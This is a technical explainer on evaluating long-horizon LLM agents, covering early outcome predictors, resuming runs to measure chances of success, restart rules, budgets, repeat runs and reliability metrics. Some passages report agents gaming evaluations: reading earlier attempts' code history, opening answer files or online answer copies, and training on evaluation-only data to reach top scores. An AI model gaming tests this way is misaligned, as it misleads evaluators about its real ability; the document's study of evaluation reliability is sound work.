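An evaluator who records predictions as results also needs them to be calibrated for the agent under test. In September 2026, Cao checked this in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, using the *EarlyEval* design without reference solutions on 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models. Cao left each model out of the predictor's training in turn and used a threshold of 0.95.

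| Prediction | Number of calls | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| Failure | 357 | 96.1% | 85.4% |

Almost half of the wrong failure predictions were for Gemini 3 Pro runs. The data set marks all of that model's runs as successes, so every failure prediction for it had to be wrong. Excluding that model, 92% of failure predictions were correct.

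Two other errors remained when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the threshold. The predictor's confidence in its success calls for GPT-5-mini was about 97%, but only 78% of those calls were correct. Its confidence in its failure calls for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 points too high.

Most other agents had smaller errors. Cao also left out two agents at a time and scored both with the same predictor, after adjusting for their overall success rates. Their calibration errors typically differed by 1.8 points for success calls and 3.9 for failure calls, below the five points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a widespread problem. Cao could not confirm the two large errors on TerminalBench, because the predictor made no success calls for GPT-5-mini there and too few failure calls for Claude Opus 4.6. The average error across agents can therefore be small even when the predictor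 is badly wrong about one of them, and the evaluator can't know in advance which one.

### Scoring a new agent by where old ones failed

Suppose older agents solve the same 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and almost never solve the other 40. A new agent solves those 60 and 10 of the other 40, so its true score is 70%. If a predictor has learned only that those 40 tasks end in failure, it will stop the new agent on all of them and record a score of 60%. The evaluation would miss the whole improvement, even though the predictor was almost always right about the older agents.

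Real predictors also use the agent's behaviour, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Shi and colleagues list the error for the top three agents on each benchmark, which allows a partial test. The next table compares the average error for those three with the average for all agents. A negative number means early stopping lowered the score.

| Benchmark | Three top agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|
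| SWE-bench Verified | −0.7 points | +0.8 points |
| TerminalBench, same model left out of training | −3.1 points | −2.0 points |
| TerminalBench, same scaffold left out of training | −1.5 points | −0.9 points |
| Toolathlon | −1.8 points | −0.9 points |

Early stopping lowered the score of every top agent listed, by 0.2 to 4.6 points. On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, the researchers used only predictions of failure for this comparison, so wrong predictions could only lower scores, and agents that succeeded more often had more successes that could be miscounted as failures. On SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers used predictions of both success and failure, the average agent's score rose but the top three agents' scores fell. The gap between the best agents and the rest shrank by about one point on each benchmark, which is too little to change the rankings much but enough to hide a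 small improvement.

Cao's audit found a pattern consistent with this. Predictions of success were wrong more often for agents that succeeded less often, and predictions of failure were wrong more often for agents that succeeded more often. An imperfect predictor would show some of this pattern even without copying old agents' results. Yao and colleagues found a related problem when they swapped the lessons their judge used. Lessons from the weaker model's runs lowered the stronger model's results by five to seven points, while lessons from the stronger model's runs raised the weaker model's results by one or two.

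None of these tests covers an agent much better than any in the training data, when an evaluator would most want to avoid the error. Shi and colleagues recommend their method for comparing versions during development and advise running agents to the end for published scores.

An evaluator can check for the problem by letting a random sample of the runs marked for stopping finish. In the example, the predictor would stop 40 runs, ten of which would succeed. If the evaluator let 20 of the 40 finish, about five would succeed, which suggests adding about ten successes to the recorded score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) supports spending money on the new agent in this way. In its tests of predicting benchmark scores for 27 newly released models, a few results from the new model improved predictions more than adding older models to the data did.

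### Which decisions a predictor can support

The main thing to ask is whether a decision compares different tasks or different runs of the same task.

| Decision | What the predictor must tell apart | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks should get more computation | Easy and hard tasks | Whether it beats the tasks' past success rates |
| Whether to stop a run | Good and bad runs of the same task | Within-task AUROC at a fixed step, and the savings after lost successes |
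| Which attempt at a task to continue | Good and bad runs of the same task | Whether its choices succeed more often than random ones |
| What result to record for a stopped run | Successes and failures by this agent | Its error rate on the agent's own completed runs |

Task-level prediction is enough for allocating computation. An evaluator could use it to give more attempts to tasks with uncertain results and fewer to those the agent nearly always solves or fails. Averaging the results within each task before averaging across tasks keeps the extra attempts from distorting the benchmark score.

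Choosing which of several attempts at a task to continue requires a predictor that uses information from each run, because a prediction based only on the task gives every attempt the same score. Even a fairly weak predictor can help. If one of two attempts will succeed, picking the right one 61% of the time is better than a coin toss, and the evaluator still gets one finished attempt.

Stopping a run needs a much stronger signal, because a mistaken stop ends a run that would have succeeded. The evaluator should let runs continue to their normal limit unless a monitor has passed the checks in the table on the same kind of agent and task.

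## Measuring a run's prospects by resuming it many times

An evaluator can measure a run's chance of success at some step by restoring its state there, letting the agent continue many times with the budget it had left, and calculating the share of continuations that succeed. This share estimates the prefix value. A trained predictor instead estimates the chance of success from what happened in other runs. Resuming the run many times takes far more computation than using a predictor, but it gives evaluators something to check other mid-run scores against.

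### How a failed run loses its chances

Before the first step, the prefix value $V(h_0)$ is the agent's pass rate on the task, $p$. After the last step, $V(h_T)$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The drop at step $t$ is $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. When the drops are added up, every value between the first and the last cancels out, so a failed run loses exactly the chance it started with:

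$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = V(h_0) - V(h_T) = p - 0 = p$$

Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, its chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, recovers to 0.2, and ends at 0. The drops are 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. Shen and colleagues divide each drop by the starting chance, $p = 0.6$, to get that step's share of the responsibility for the failure. The second step has two thirds of it, and the third has a negative share because the agent partly recovered.

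These shares compare each action with what the same agent would usually have done. If an agent almost always makes a certain mistake when it reaches a particular point, its chance of success is already low before the mistake, and making it barely lowers that chance further.

### A test for any mid-run score

As long as the agent keeps behaving in its usual way, the prefix value has no expected drift:

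$$\mathbb{E}[\,V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t\,] = V(h_t)$$

This is because $V(h_t)$ already averages over everything that might happen next. If the chance of success is 0.5 now and the next step lowers it to 0.2 a quarter of the time, it must average 0.6 the rest of the time, since $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this property in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* and use it to train a model that estimates a robot's chance of success.

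An evaluator can use the same property to test any score meant to be a chance of success, with only ordinary complete runs. The evaluator records the score at two fixed steps, such as 20 and 40, and averages the change over all runs. A run that has ended by step 40 is given a score of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the score is correct, the average change should be zero, apart from sampling error. The same should hold within any group the evaluator could have picked out at step 20, such as runs that scored above 0.7. Grouping runs by their final result would invalidate the test, because even a correct score falls to zero in failed runs.

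A progress bar fails this test because it starts near zero and rises in most runs, including many that fail. Wu and colleagues note a similar problem in many reward models for robots, which become unreliable on failed attempts because they learn from expert demonstrations in which progress always increases. Checkpoint grades can drift too. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the average grade rose by 0.14 between 30 minutes and the end, so early grades tended to underestimate final ones. Adding 0.14 to every early grade would fix the average but would still underestimate slow agents' final grades. The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected usually drifted downward.

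A score can pass this test and still be useless for judging a run. A score that always equals the task's pass rate never drifts, but it is the same for good and bad runs. A score can also swing too much even if it has no drift on average. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that the expected movement of correct beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a run followed to its end, this means the squared changes in a correct score add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$, the total is 0.25. If a judge model's rating jumps up or down by 0.2 at each of 20 steps, the total is 0.8, so the rating is moving more than the evidence justifies.

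Estimates of a run's chances look more accurate than they are when they are made with knowledge of the result. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, includes a prompt that states that a coding run failed and asks a model to estimate the chance of success at each step, reasoning backward from the failure. The resulting curve is bound to fall because the prompt gives the model the result. The curve reflects the model's judgment of where the run went wrong and does not measure the agent's chances at the time.

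### From a recorded run to a curve

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for coding agents in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Their main agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B in a simple scaffold with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each of 150 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified eight times. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. The researchers studied failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, because an agent that never solves a task has no chance of success to lose during a run.

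They first rebuilt each run by having their software re-execute the recorded commands in order in a fresh copy of the original environment. After every step, the software compared the output, the exit code and the changed files with the original record, ignoring expected differences such as timestamps. If anything else differed, they discarded the run. The anchors are the points at which they saved the environment: at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the last step.

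For each continuation, the agent received the saved environment, the original conversation up to that step with nothing added, and only the steps left in its budget. A new random seed allowed it to act differently each time, and the benchmark's own tests graded the result. The researchers used continuations in five stages:

| Stage | What the researchers did | Average continuations per run |
|---|---|---|
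| Screening | Ran 8 continuations from every anchor | 111 |
| Narrowing | Where neighbouring anchors differed by at least 0.25, ran 8 from the midpoint and repeated this in the half with the larger drop | 35 |
| Confirmation | Raised the total to 32 on each side of the largest drop | 72 |
| Point of no return | Raised the total to 24 where no continuation had succeeded | 58 |
| Judge labels | Ran at least 16 on each side of the steps that judge models had marked as the first mistake | 55 |

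One curve requires 331 continuations in total, compared with 1,200 runs for the agent's original attempts at all 150 tasks. On a benchmark where a full attempt costs $48, such as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 331 full attempts would cost about $16,000, although a continuation is usually shorter than a full run.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error of an estimate from $K$ continuations is

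$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

At $V = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.09 with 32. The difference between two anchors with eight continuations each has a standard error of 0.25, as large as the difference that triggers the narrowing stage. Chance alone will therefore produce some apparent drops, which is why the confirmation stage is necessary. Chance also produces apparent recoveries. The estimate rose by at least 0.25 between neighbouring points in 33 of 47 curves, but only two curves had a rise too large to be explained by noise.

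### Points of no return

A point of no return is the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit on the agent's chance of success stays below 0.15. Shen and colleagues use a one-sided 95% limit. If all 24 continuations fail, the limit is 0.10 and the point qualifies. A single success raises the limit to 0.19, which is too high, so the search continues.

The term "point of no return" is slightly too strong, because a chance of success just under 15% isn't zero. In two runs, that point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. The agent had solved those tasks in two of its first eight attempts, probably with some luck.

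A visible error doesn't mark this point, because a run can still succeed after an invalid step. *Prefix Executability* counts such successes separately from those with no invalid step. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for a similar point by making the agent choose again at one step and then continue. Choosing again at an early step also changes every later decision, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore takes the latest step at which a new choice still changes the result, but has tested this rule only on small artificial examples.

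Points of no return also matter in training. Once failure is certain, nothing the agent does later can have contributed to it. If a robot drops a hammer and runs out of time trying to pick it up, training shouldn't discourage it from trying. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, had a model find the last visible error that the robot didn't recover from, and removed the penalty for every action after it. Robots trained this way succeeded more often on average than those penalised for the whole run.

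### Where the runs were lost

Shen and colleagues completed curves for 47 failed runs. In 17 of them, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, while in the other 30 the loss was gradual. The decisive step, where the largest drop occurred, came a median of 28% of the way through the run, which is consistent with the annotated studies that placed decisive errors early. The point of no return came a median of six steps later.

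In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one of these, the agent was investigating a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When the run was resumed 32 times from the point where the agent had read the right part of the code, 9 continuations succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the problem must be in a different file and searched for it. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded, because the agent had settled on a wrong explanation, though the search itself was harmless. A checkpoint that graded code changes would have had nothing to grade until step 23.

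A run that ends in failure can have excellent prospects partway through. In another run, on a Django task, two of eight continuations succeeded from step 60 and all eight succeeded from step 70, but the original run reached its point of no return at step 93 and failed. An evaluator who stopped it at step 60 because it looked weak would have missed the recovery, but recording a success at step 70 would also have been wrong.

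The exact decisive steps are less certain than they look from these figures. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Gradual losses were especially hard to locate because they consist of several small drops, and it is difficult to tell which is largest.

### Judges' first mistakes and measured drops

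Four judge models read the same failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. The chance of success didn't drop at 64 of the 95 steps they marked. Some steps were marked by more than one judge, so there were 162 labels in total, and 107 of them (66%) were on steps where the chance didn't drop. Only seven labels fell on the decisive drop, while 67 came before it and 88 after it. Of those 88, 43 came after the point of no return.

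The judges also often disagreed with each other. Less closely related judges gave the same answer on at most 21 of the 57 runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are closely related, agreed on 52. More careful readers marked few mistakes in successful runs. A human annotator marked a mistake in one of ten, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same plain pages, marked none. But both still made the main error of marking mistakes at points where the chance of success didn't drop. This was true of 5 of the human's 10 tested labels and 9 of Claude's 12.

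This doesn't prove that the marked steps were correct. With 16 continuations on each side, a real drop of 0.1 can easily look like no drop, and after the point of no return the chance of success is already so low that it can barely fall further. A mistake that the agent nearly always makes wouldn't show up either, because continuations started before the mistake would usually repeat it. In *TrajAudit*, correcting the marked error did rescue failed runs, but people supplied the right action, while resuming a run only lets the same agent choose again. A judge's label may therefore help a developer who wants to fix the agent, even if it doesn't help an evaluator decide when to restart it.

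### What restarting gains

Restarting makes sense when a fresh attempt with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current run:

$$R(x, B-t) > V(h_t)$$

Here $R(x, B-t)$ is the chance that a new run of task $x$ succeeds within the remaining $B-t$ steps. Suppose an agent solves a task within 100 steps 60% of the time. If it solves the task within 50 steps 40% of the time, at least one of two 50-step attempts succeeds $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the time, slightly better than one long run. If it solves the task within 50 steps only 20% of the time, that figure falls to 36%. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that for any fixed cutoff, there are tasks on which never restarting does better.

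Shen and colleagues calculated how much different restart rules would gain. They defined the restart point as the first step at which a fresh attempt's estimated chance of success exceeds the prefix value by at least 0.10. Of the 47 failed runs, 30 had such a point.

| When the agent restarts | Success on the failed runs | Success on a random run of these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
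| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On failed runs alone, the labels from the two GPT-6 judges did slightly better than the measured restart points. They did worse overall because those judges also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those runs throws away successes. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that the measured rules would never restart a run that was going to succeed, which accounts for part of those rules' advantage.

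The researchers then ran 240 fresh attempts, eight from each restart point, with the remaining budget. These succeeded 39% of the time, below the predicted 45% but above the estimated 26% for continuing. But 13 of the 30 restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same. Fresh attempts there succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as the estimated 27% for continuing. At the 17 later points, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers used the same noisy estimates both to choose these points and to calculate the success rate for continuing.

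Restarting can help an agent whose run is going badly, but identifying such a run with hundreds of continuations takes more compute than a restart could save. Signals that need less compute haven't helped as much. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated restarts using 147,002 recorded coding runs and gave every strategy the same token budget. Letting each run continue beat both random restarts and restarts guided by a trained predictor in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold. At 20,000 tokens, the predictors could not distinguish good runs of a task from bad ones.

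A restart can keep some of the earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) gives the new attempt a fresh budget and the code edits from the old one. In one test that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, this raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing reached 66.8%. But keeping the whole environment can do harm. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) had new agents continue from promising saved states of earlier runs. These agents succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts, compared with 17 of 25 for fresh retries on the same total token budget. The saved states often contained wrong partial solutions, and the new agents had to use tokens to work out what the earlier agents had done.

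### How far the measurements can be trusted

The curves cover two open-weight agents in one scaffold on one benchmark. The second agent, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in half as many attempts as the first. Judges' labels did about as badly on its runs as on the first agent's, but restarting from the measured point raised its expected success by only 0.05.

Replay failed for 24 of the 94 runs the researchers tried to rebuild, mostly because commands printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. Runs that send emails or make payments would be even harder to rebuild, since nobody can safely repeat those actions. Saving the environment during the original run avoids replaying commands, and it can take little time and storage. In *RippleCP* (2026), saving a coding agent's state took about 4 seconds and 14 megabytes, and restoring it took 10 seconds.

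The saved state has to include everything the agent's later work depends on. Graviet and Shah built a task in which the agent's progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. New agents finished the task in four of five attempts when they started from a full copy of the machine, but in none of five when they started from the saved code changes. Copies of files also miss programs that are still running. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids this problem by forbidding background programs, so all lasting state is on disk, while *DeltaBox* (2026) saves running programs along with the files.

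A restored copy can seem perfect and still behave differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. The copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% did, because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. An evaluator should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run and not just with other copies. The final grades never differed, and a prefix value averages over random events, so the omission may do little harm when estimating that value, but it matters more when reproducing one particular run.

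Prefix values also depend on how many steps remain. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% used up their remaining steps and failed. When the researchers restored the full 100 steps at every anchor, the decisive step moved later in four of ten runs by the main agent and in all ten by the second agent. A late drop in prefix value may therefore reflect a shortage of steps rather than a bad decision.

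### A version for a small budget

In simulation, the full schedule without the judge-label stage uses about 276 continuations and finds the exact decisive step 28% of the time. Using only screening and narrowing needs 147 continuations but finds the exact step 16% of the time. Starting the search from a judge's label saved almost no continuations.

A small team can look for the point of no return instead. For a failed run of 64 steps, the evaluator restores the midpoint and lets the agent continue up to eight times, stopping at the first success. If the agent succeeds, the run wasn't yet lost and the search moves to the later half. If all eight attempts fail, it moves to the earlier half. Six rounds narrow the search to a single step, and 16 more continuations from that step bring its total to the 24 needed to certify it. The search takes at most 64 continuations, and usually fewer, because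 a state with a 50% chance of success needs only two on average to produce one. If any of the last 16 succeed, the evaluator has to look later in the run. The method assumes that runs seldom recover after their chances collapse, which was true of nearly all the curves.

Spreading the continuations over many runs is a better way to learn when an agent usually loses its chance of success. Ten failed runs with three saved points each and eight continuations per point take 240 continuations, fewer than one full curve needs. Each of the three points then has 80 results across the runs, so its average for those ten runs has a standard error of at most 0.06. Ten runs from a handful of tasks are still weak evidence about other tasks. Adding some successful runs shows whether a low prefix value is specific to failures or normal at that stage.

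Resuming runs is worthwhile when the answer will guide many later decisions. For example, a developer who plans to train an agent on judges' "first mistake" labels could test a few dozen of them first. Resuming can also help examine a failure that keeps recurring in expensive runs. It is a poor way to compare agents, since 331 fresh runs would cover 41 tasks eight times each. And on tasks that an agent always solves or never solves, which made up most of the 150 here, an evaluator can learn nearly as much from the pass rate alone.

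## Planning and reporting an evaluation of long tasks

When comparing agents, an evaluator learns more from fresh full runs than from resumed runs on the same budget. The plan should start with what the evaluator wants to decide, because that determines how many full runs are needed and whether shorter runs would be enough. The evaluator can then define success, choose tasks, set a budget, decide how many times to repeat each task, and test any mid-run score that might replace full runs.

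### Start from the decision

An evaluation that suits one reader can mislead another. Princeton University's *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes researchers who want to know whether a change improved a model from companies choosing a system for a product. Companies need costs in dollars, because a stand-in such as model size doesn't show what they will pay.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably.

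Before running anything, the evaluator should write down the smallest difference that would change the decision. A company that would switch agents only for a ten-point gain needs far fewer runs than one that would switch for a three-point gain.

### Define success and choose the tasks

Success should be defined clearly enough that two experts would reach the same verdict. Anthropic recommends telling the agent everything the grader will check and writing a reference solution that passes. If a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. METR found tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

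The evaluator should also decide in advance how to handle runs that break the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

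Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early in development, when changes tend to have large effects, but detecting smaller effects takes more tasks. The tasks should cover the lengths that matter for the decision, because success on short tasks poorly predicts success on long ones.

Some tasks should stay unused until the final comparison. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a team that used one set of tasks to confirm two candidate agents, and built a third after seeing the first result. That set could no longer provide an independent test of the third candidate.

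Each run also needs a clean environment. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage on some tasks by reading the code history left by earlier attempts. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents could open a file containing the correct answers to GAIA questions, and that many went directly to online copies of the answers.

### Set the budget and decide how to count stopped runs

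A small trial can show how much time the slowest agent needs. The evaluator should then report how often each agent reaches the time limit. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the limit stopped 12.6% of a larger model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of a smaller model's. The larger model's results therefore depended partly on the time limit, which had almost no effect on the smaller model's results.

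The evaluator should grade the state left by every run, whatever ended it, because a run that reaches a time or step limit may still have succeeded. *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether five models could get published research software working. Of the 94 runs that reached a limit, 15 had already done enough to pass. Of the 161 runs that agents ended themselves, 102 failed.

Suppose that 40 of 100 runs succeed within a three-hour limit, 35 fail, and 25 are stopped at the limit with the work unfinished. The success rate within three hours is 40% of all 100 runs. If we want the success rate with unlimited time, the 25 stopped runs are censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was clear. That rate lies between 40% and 65%, depending on how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Dropping the stopped runs gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which assumes that they would have succeeded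 as often as the others.

Survival analysis can combine runs with different limits. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats the time an agent needs to succeed as censored when the budget runs out first. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 runs one hour and another 100 runs three hours. Of the 200 runs, 60 succeed in the first hour. Of the 70 unsolved runs that have a three-hour limit, 14 succeed later. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the shares still unsolved after each period:

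$$1-\frac{140}{200}\times\frac{56}{70}=44\%$$

The simple average, 74 successes out of 200, is only 37% because half the runs never had the extra two hours. In this calculation, a run the agent gives up on counts as unsolved until its own time limit.

The method works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run was going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts a step limit fixed in advance as such a reason, but not agent output that the software couldn't read. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can't treat a run as censored if a monitor stopped it because it looked unpromising.

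Evaluations need a separate rule for breakdowns in the testing equipment. In *MorpheusAI* (2026), agents built computer simulations of living tissue and had four hours per run. When a run lost its model service or test environment, the researchers restarted it with an empty workspace and the full budget. They counted time-outs and invalid files as results. Only four of GPT-6.1 Sol's 225 runs and none of GPT-6 Luna's 375 reached the four-hour limit, so the limit can hardly have affected the comparison.

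### Decide how many tasks and repeats to run

With only one run per task, a change of budget can look effective when it did nothing. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a model solved 21 of 30 problems under the standard limits and seemed to do better under other limits. But in two repeats under the standard limits, it solved 27 each time. The limits still mattered, since a limit had stopped the run in 59 of the model's 71 failures across all settings.

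Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each set-up on all 500 tasks ten times. With no change to the set-up, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite the study's estimate that detecting a real two-point gain takes about nine passes through the benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36.

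Variation can matter even more on a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agent and model combinations 52 times. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the two apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

With $m$ tasks and $k$ runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

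$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

The between-task variance, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. The within-task variance, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much repeated runs of the same task differ. For pass/fail results, $\sigma_w^2$ is the average across tasks of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success on a task.

Adding tasks reduces the error from both between-task and within-task variance, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the within-task part. In a 400-run example from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, and running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

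The first term applies when the tasks represent a larger group of similar tasks. If the evaluator cares only about these tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so only the second term remains.

Two agents being compared should attempt the same tasks, so that unusually easy or hard tasks affect both. For each of the $m$ tasks, the evaluator averages each agent's repeats and takes the difference between the two averages. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{m}$. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one set-up led by 0.054 on average. Its lead of 0.300 on one task added 0.060 to that average, so the other set-up did slightly better on average across the remaining four. Repeating every task three times still left only five differences to analyse.

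### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show how often an agent would succeed at least once in several attempts, or every time. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $k$ runs of a task, the estimates for $j$ attempts are

$$\text{at least once}=1-\frac{\binom{k-c}{j}}{\binom{k}{j}}, \qquad \text{every time}=\frac{\binom{c}{j}}{\binom{k}{j}}$$

Here $\binom{k}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ runs from $k$. If two of four runs succeed, five of the six possible pairs contain at least one success and one contains two, so the estimates are 83% and 17%. The evaluator averages each estimate over all tasks. The usual names for these measures in benchmarks are pass@k and pass^k.

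Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others.

The first measure suits work where someone can reliably recognise a good attempt and discard the rest. Success every time matters more for an agent that deals with customers without supervision.

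### Measure reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues include repeatable results in a broader set of twelve reliability metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy remains after tool faults, changes to the environment, or reworded instructions |
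| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent avoids breaking rules, and how mild the violations are when it does break them |

The metric for consistent outcomes is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them.

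The researchers tested 15 models on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs of each. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability rose only slightly. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Rewording the instructions affected some models far more than tool faults did. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their real success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which tasks they would fail. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

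On Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because the score includes how well models handle tool faults and changes to the environment, which most already do well. The overall score leaves out safety because averaging could hide rare but severe harm.

An agent can be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. Small samples also raise the score. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but it averages 0.20 with five runs, so evaluators should compare consistency only between agents with the same number of runs per task.

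Rabanser and colleagues note that existing benchmarks use tasks lasting minutes, so their results may not carry over to tasks lasting hours. Applying the metrics to longer tasks can be expensive. Evaluators can measure consistency using the repeat runs they already need, but measuring robustness requires extra runs. At $50 a run, testing three kinds of disturbance once on each of 50 tasks would cost $7,500 per agent.

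### Early measures in medicine

An evaluator who can't complete enough full runs may want to use a mid-run score instead. Medical researchers similarly use surrogate endpoints, which are early or easily measured results that stand in for the ones patients care about. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a successful example. Trials had already shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, so a trial of a new blood-pressure drug needed only to show that the drug lowered it.

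The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a classic example of a misleading intermediate measure. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a known sign of higher risk, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent sudden death. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains that the trial gave patients one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. The treatment suppressed the irregular beats, but *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* reports that it increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms. A measure can therefore predict which patients will die but still mislead doctors about which treatment saves lives.

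In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate must do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
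- Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

CAST's surrogate failed the last condition, since the drugs affected patients' risk of death in ways that the count of irregular beats didn't capture.

*Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* applied Prentice's criteria to a cancer trial. Relapse or death within three years strongly predicted death within five, and treatment had no significant further effect among patients with the same three-year result. That doesn't prove there was no further effect. The prediction is also partly circular, because deaths within three years count as deaths within five. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic.

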